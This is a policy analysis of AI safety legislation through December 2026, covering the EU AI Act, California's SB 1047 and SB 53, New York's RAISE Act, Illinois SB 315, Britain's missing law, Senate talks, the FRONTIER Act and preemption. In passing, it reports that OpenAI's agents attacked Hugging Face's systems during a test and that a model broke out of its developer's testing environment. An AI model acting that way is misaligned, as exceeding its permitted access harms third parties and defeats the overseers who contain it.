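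## Laws that turn cooperation into duties

By December 2026 the EU, California, New York and Illinois had turned some of the voluntary practices in Anthropic's draft bill into legal duties, while the US Congress and the British Parliament had passed no such law. Years of voluntary cooperation gave lawmakers practices to copy, but may also have delayed some laws and weakened others.

### The EU's AI Act

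Since August 2, 2025, every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had some basic duties, such as documenting the model and having a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, have four more. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists them:

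- evaluate the model, either internally or with outside help;
- assess and reduce its risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against cyberattacks.

Some AI developers did not welcome the law. In May 2023, eight days after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said in London that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply. He withdrew the threat within days. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The final act kept the duties in broad terms and left the details to a code of practice.

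Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, while xAI signed one chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it obeys the act.

The hardest argument was about outside evaluators. The act does not require them, and industry objected that the code went further than the law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the group drafting the rules on reducing risk, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

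For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine a model directly, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access or giving false information.

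On paper this passes all four tests of oversight, unlike the American and British testing arrangements. In practice, the AI Office has only begun to use its powers, with the requests for information it sent that summer. The act also has no licensing system, so a developer doesn't need the office's permission to release a model. If officials find a serious danger, people will probably already be using the model.

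### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California tried a much stricter approach first. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies renting out large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were.

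OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who apologised in Sydney two years later, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. This was partly consistent with OpenAI's 2023 request for federal licensing, but the bill did not even require a licence. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill.

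Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

Newsom signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

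Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or had a testing agreement with CAISI. That would have let developers substitute a voluntary arrangement for a legal duty.

California's legislature amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require outside auditors, then removed the requirement. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside auditors. In 2026, California passed two more laws on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first introduced, SB 813 would have let developers seek certification from private bodies approved by the state, and AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors.

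SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still writes them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a particular test for biological risk before every release, then skips it for one model. Since the start of 2026, the attorney general has been able to sue over this. But the developer can delete the promise before skipping the test, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days and still explains how it assesses catastrophic risks. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented this.

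### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. Earlier versions included outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on releasing high-risk models, but CSIS found none of these in the final text. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final law and asked for a federal one.

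New York did keep one rule that is stricter than California's, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois went further than either state in 2026. Its SB 315 requires outside audits, and auditors must produce a report identifying any failure to comply or face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that this could discourage independent researchers from evaluating models, a real danger when so few people are qualified to do it.

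| Bill | Outcome | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audits | Ability to shut a model down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | 72 hours | Required | Required |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | Optional | Not required |
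| Illinois SB 315 | Law, passed in 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Required | Not required |

Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies the state laws cover. CSIS concluded from public estimates of training computation that SB 53's criteria would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. That count is probably too low, because most developers no longer disclose how much computation they use. Anthropic, for example, has published a framework for complying with SB 53.

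### Tested practice or a ceiling set by companies

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a transparency proposal from Anthropic. The strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. After California settled on SB 53, New York's law and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it, which CSIS describes as a possible "lock-in effect".

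Voluntary cooperation can be read as a trial period. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 sixteen companies promised to write their own, and California's SB 53 made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers in 2025. Legislators could see that companies could write such documents and still release products, and a law based on existing practice is less likely to demand something impossible. A law also binds companies that joined reluctantly. xAI missed its Seoul deadline by months without penalty, but under SB 53 a similar delay could bring a fine.

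The other reading is that companies decided how far the law could go. The California and New York bills lost the provisions that would have constrained companies most, namely outside audits and limits on releasing dangerous models. CSIS attributes the loss of the audit requirements to industry opposition. A company that already publishes a framework gives up little when the law requires one, so its support shows only that it finds the law acceptable.

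Both readings treat industry as the main influence, which doesn't fit several cases well. In Utah, a modest bill failed because the federal government opposed it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed the bill, which was much like SB 53 and would have required a public safety plan and incident reports within 15 days. It passed a House committee with no votes against it. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the proposal died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

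Illinois, by contrast, kept its audit requirement. Connecticut also enacted a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked the governor to veto it.

On balance, the second reading describes California and New York in 2025 better than it describes the debate a year later. The CSIS analysis ends in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It found that kill-switch requirements had lost support, but by December some members of Congress were proposing one. What lawmakers would consider seems to have depended on recent events as well as on what companies would accept.

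Companies' voluntary practices also had some influence on what the laws leave out. The American state laws define catastrophic risk by large numbers of deaths or $1 billion in damage, similar to how developers describe the dangers they test for. The EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. None of the four American bills in the table addresses teenagers' dependence on chatbots.

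### Britain's missing law

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won the election that July, but by early December 2026 Britain still had no such law.

Britain is probably the best evidence that cooperation can delay legislation. UK AISI gets early access to most leading models and publishes useful results, so a minister can reasonably say that the current arrangement works. A bill would take parliamentary time and might annoy companies whose help the institute needs. If the companies had refused access after 2024, as several did at first, a law would have been much easier to justify.

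But ministers had other reasons to wait. They wanted American AI companies to invest in Britain, and the Trump administration disliked foreign regulation of those companies. The government might have delayed even if UK AISI had never existed.

Because of the delay, Ofcom could use only persuasion to deal with the separate Grok app. Of the four tests, Britain does well on information and independent judgement, but badly on the power to act and consequences for refusal.

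### The Senate talks

In September 2026 a binding federal law briefly looked close. Gold reported on September 10 that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar might introduce their bill the following week.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the bill's terms, which Reuters had obtained. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

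They disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. A duty of care means little for oversight if the company alone judges whether it has met that duty.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Early that morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said he was frustrated and that there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill. Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord later that day, so it did not cause the talks to stall, though it may have reduced the pressure to restart them.

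Opponents also blocked a separate bill that would have given the government 45 days' access to new models, compared with the 30 days of voluntary access in Trump's June order.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in the House on July 23, 2026. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems a week earlier. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, mentioned a model that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. She said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors", according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Trahan's office.

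The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pass an independent audit every year.
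- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which can see unredacted records at any time.

If the verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary can then suspend the model's release, development or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order. After the hearing, the developer can go to court.

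These powers would fill two gaps that the events of 2026 exposed. An order could cover internal use, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The developer would also have a right to a hearing, which Anthropic lacked in June.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and face a judge afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first, which would be slower in an emergency. Both proposals would stop other federal bodies from restricting a model on these grounds. The FRONTIER Act included this limit almost three months before Anthropic's draft became public, so the idea was not simply Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from the Pentagon.

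The FRONTIER Act's penalties are also much larger than those in state law. A developer that refused for 60 days to publish its framework would owe at most $1 million under SB 53, if a court counted the refusal as one violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, which allows up to $1 million per violation per day, it could owe $60 million. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

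In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The group also objected to the bill's override of state law, which turned out to be its most contested part.

### Preemption

When federal law preempts, or overrides, state law, it can set either a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gave them 72 hours. If the federal rule is a ceiling, New York's deadline is void. If it is a floor, New York's deadline stands, and a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours.

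As introduced, the FRONTIER Act came close to setting a ceiling on state law, because it barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the restriction targeted. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and apply their general laws. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called the broader three-year override in the June draft a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call (2026).

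On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not yet released the full text. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective, which might be hard to tell if a state set a shorter reporting deadline but defined fewer events as incidents.

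Companies have a reasonable argument for a single standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate where CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said conflicting state rules cost smaller businesses most. His argument is strong for laws that cover every website or app. It is weak for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to comply with two nearly identical laws.

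Fiefia, the Utah legislator, answered that states act because Congress has not. He wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave subjects such as children's safety and fraud to the states. He said of a proposed three-year override that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state laws without waiting for Congress. Its December 2025 order barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the agency has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

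xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state backed down before any court ruled. In May 2026, the governor signed a weaker replacement. The company and the federal government were partners in this case, but their aim was to reduce oversight.

### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

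Even with a majority, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and two-thirds of the House. Any law will therefore probably have to be one that Trump is willing to sign or that many Republicans are willing to pass over his veto.

The FRONTIER Act will also have to be reintroduced, because bills expire when each Congress ends. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Besides the new rule on state laws, the revised bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. These changes make the bill stronger, but it would be harder to pass without its Republican co-author.

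Other proposals go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. These proposals could make the FRONTIER Act look moderate, but they could also split its supporters.

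Democrats have not agreed on who should lead the work either. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, but WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* found that some incoming committee heads were noncommittal. Cruz opposed the idea but hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. On December 4 the Associated Press reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state rules. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public was paying attention and states were passing laws.

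### Comparison with platform law

AI law came faster than platform law. A fair comparison starts when Facebook and ChatGPT each reached about 100 million users, which was August 2008 for Facebook and, by one analyst's estimate, January 2023 for ChatGPT.

| Measure | Social media platforms | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 100 million users to the first lasting duties written for the industry | More than nine years (Germany's NetzDG, January 2018) | About two and a half years (EU AI Act, August 2025) |
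| Independent audits | Required every year for the largest services in the EU | Required in Illinois, and with exceptions under the EU's voluntary code |
| Access for outside researchers | A legal right for approved researchers in the EU | No comparable right in the AI Act |
| Maximum EU fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher |

California had binding rules for frontier AI developers three years after ChatGPT reached 100 million users, while Congress never passed a comparable law on the design of social media platforms. Biden's reporting duty for AI developers came even sooner, about a year after ChatGPT reached that size, but Trump repealed it.

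Platform law gives outsiders more access, however. Under the EU's code for AI models, signatories give some independent evaluators free access to their models, but the companies decide who qualifies. The Digital Services Act now covers ChatGPT too, as a very large search engine. It may therefore let researchers learn more about ChatGPT than the AI Act does, even though the EU wrote it before most people had used a chatbot.

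Meta falls under both kinds of law, which allows a direct comparison of fines. Based on its 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, its maximum fine would be about $6 billion under the AI Act and $12 billion under the Digital Services Act. A single violation of SB 53 could cost it $1 million, less than three minutes of revenue. A full year of fines at the FRONTIER Act's rate of $1 million a day would total $365 million, about 0.2% of its revenue.

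Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, but even a small one can matter if it comes with a public finding that a company broke its safety promises, because customers, investors and injured people can use it. Even so, a developer deciding whether to delay a model worth billions would have little financial reason to fear SB 53.
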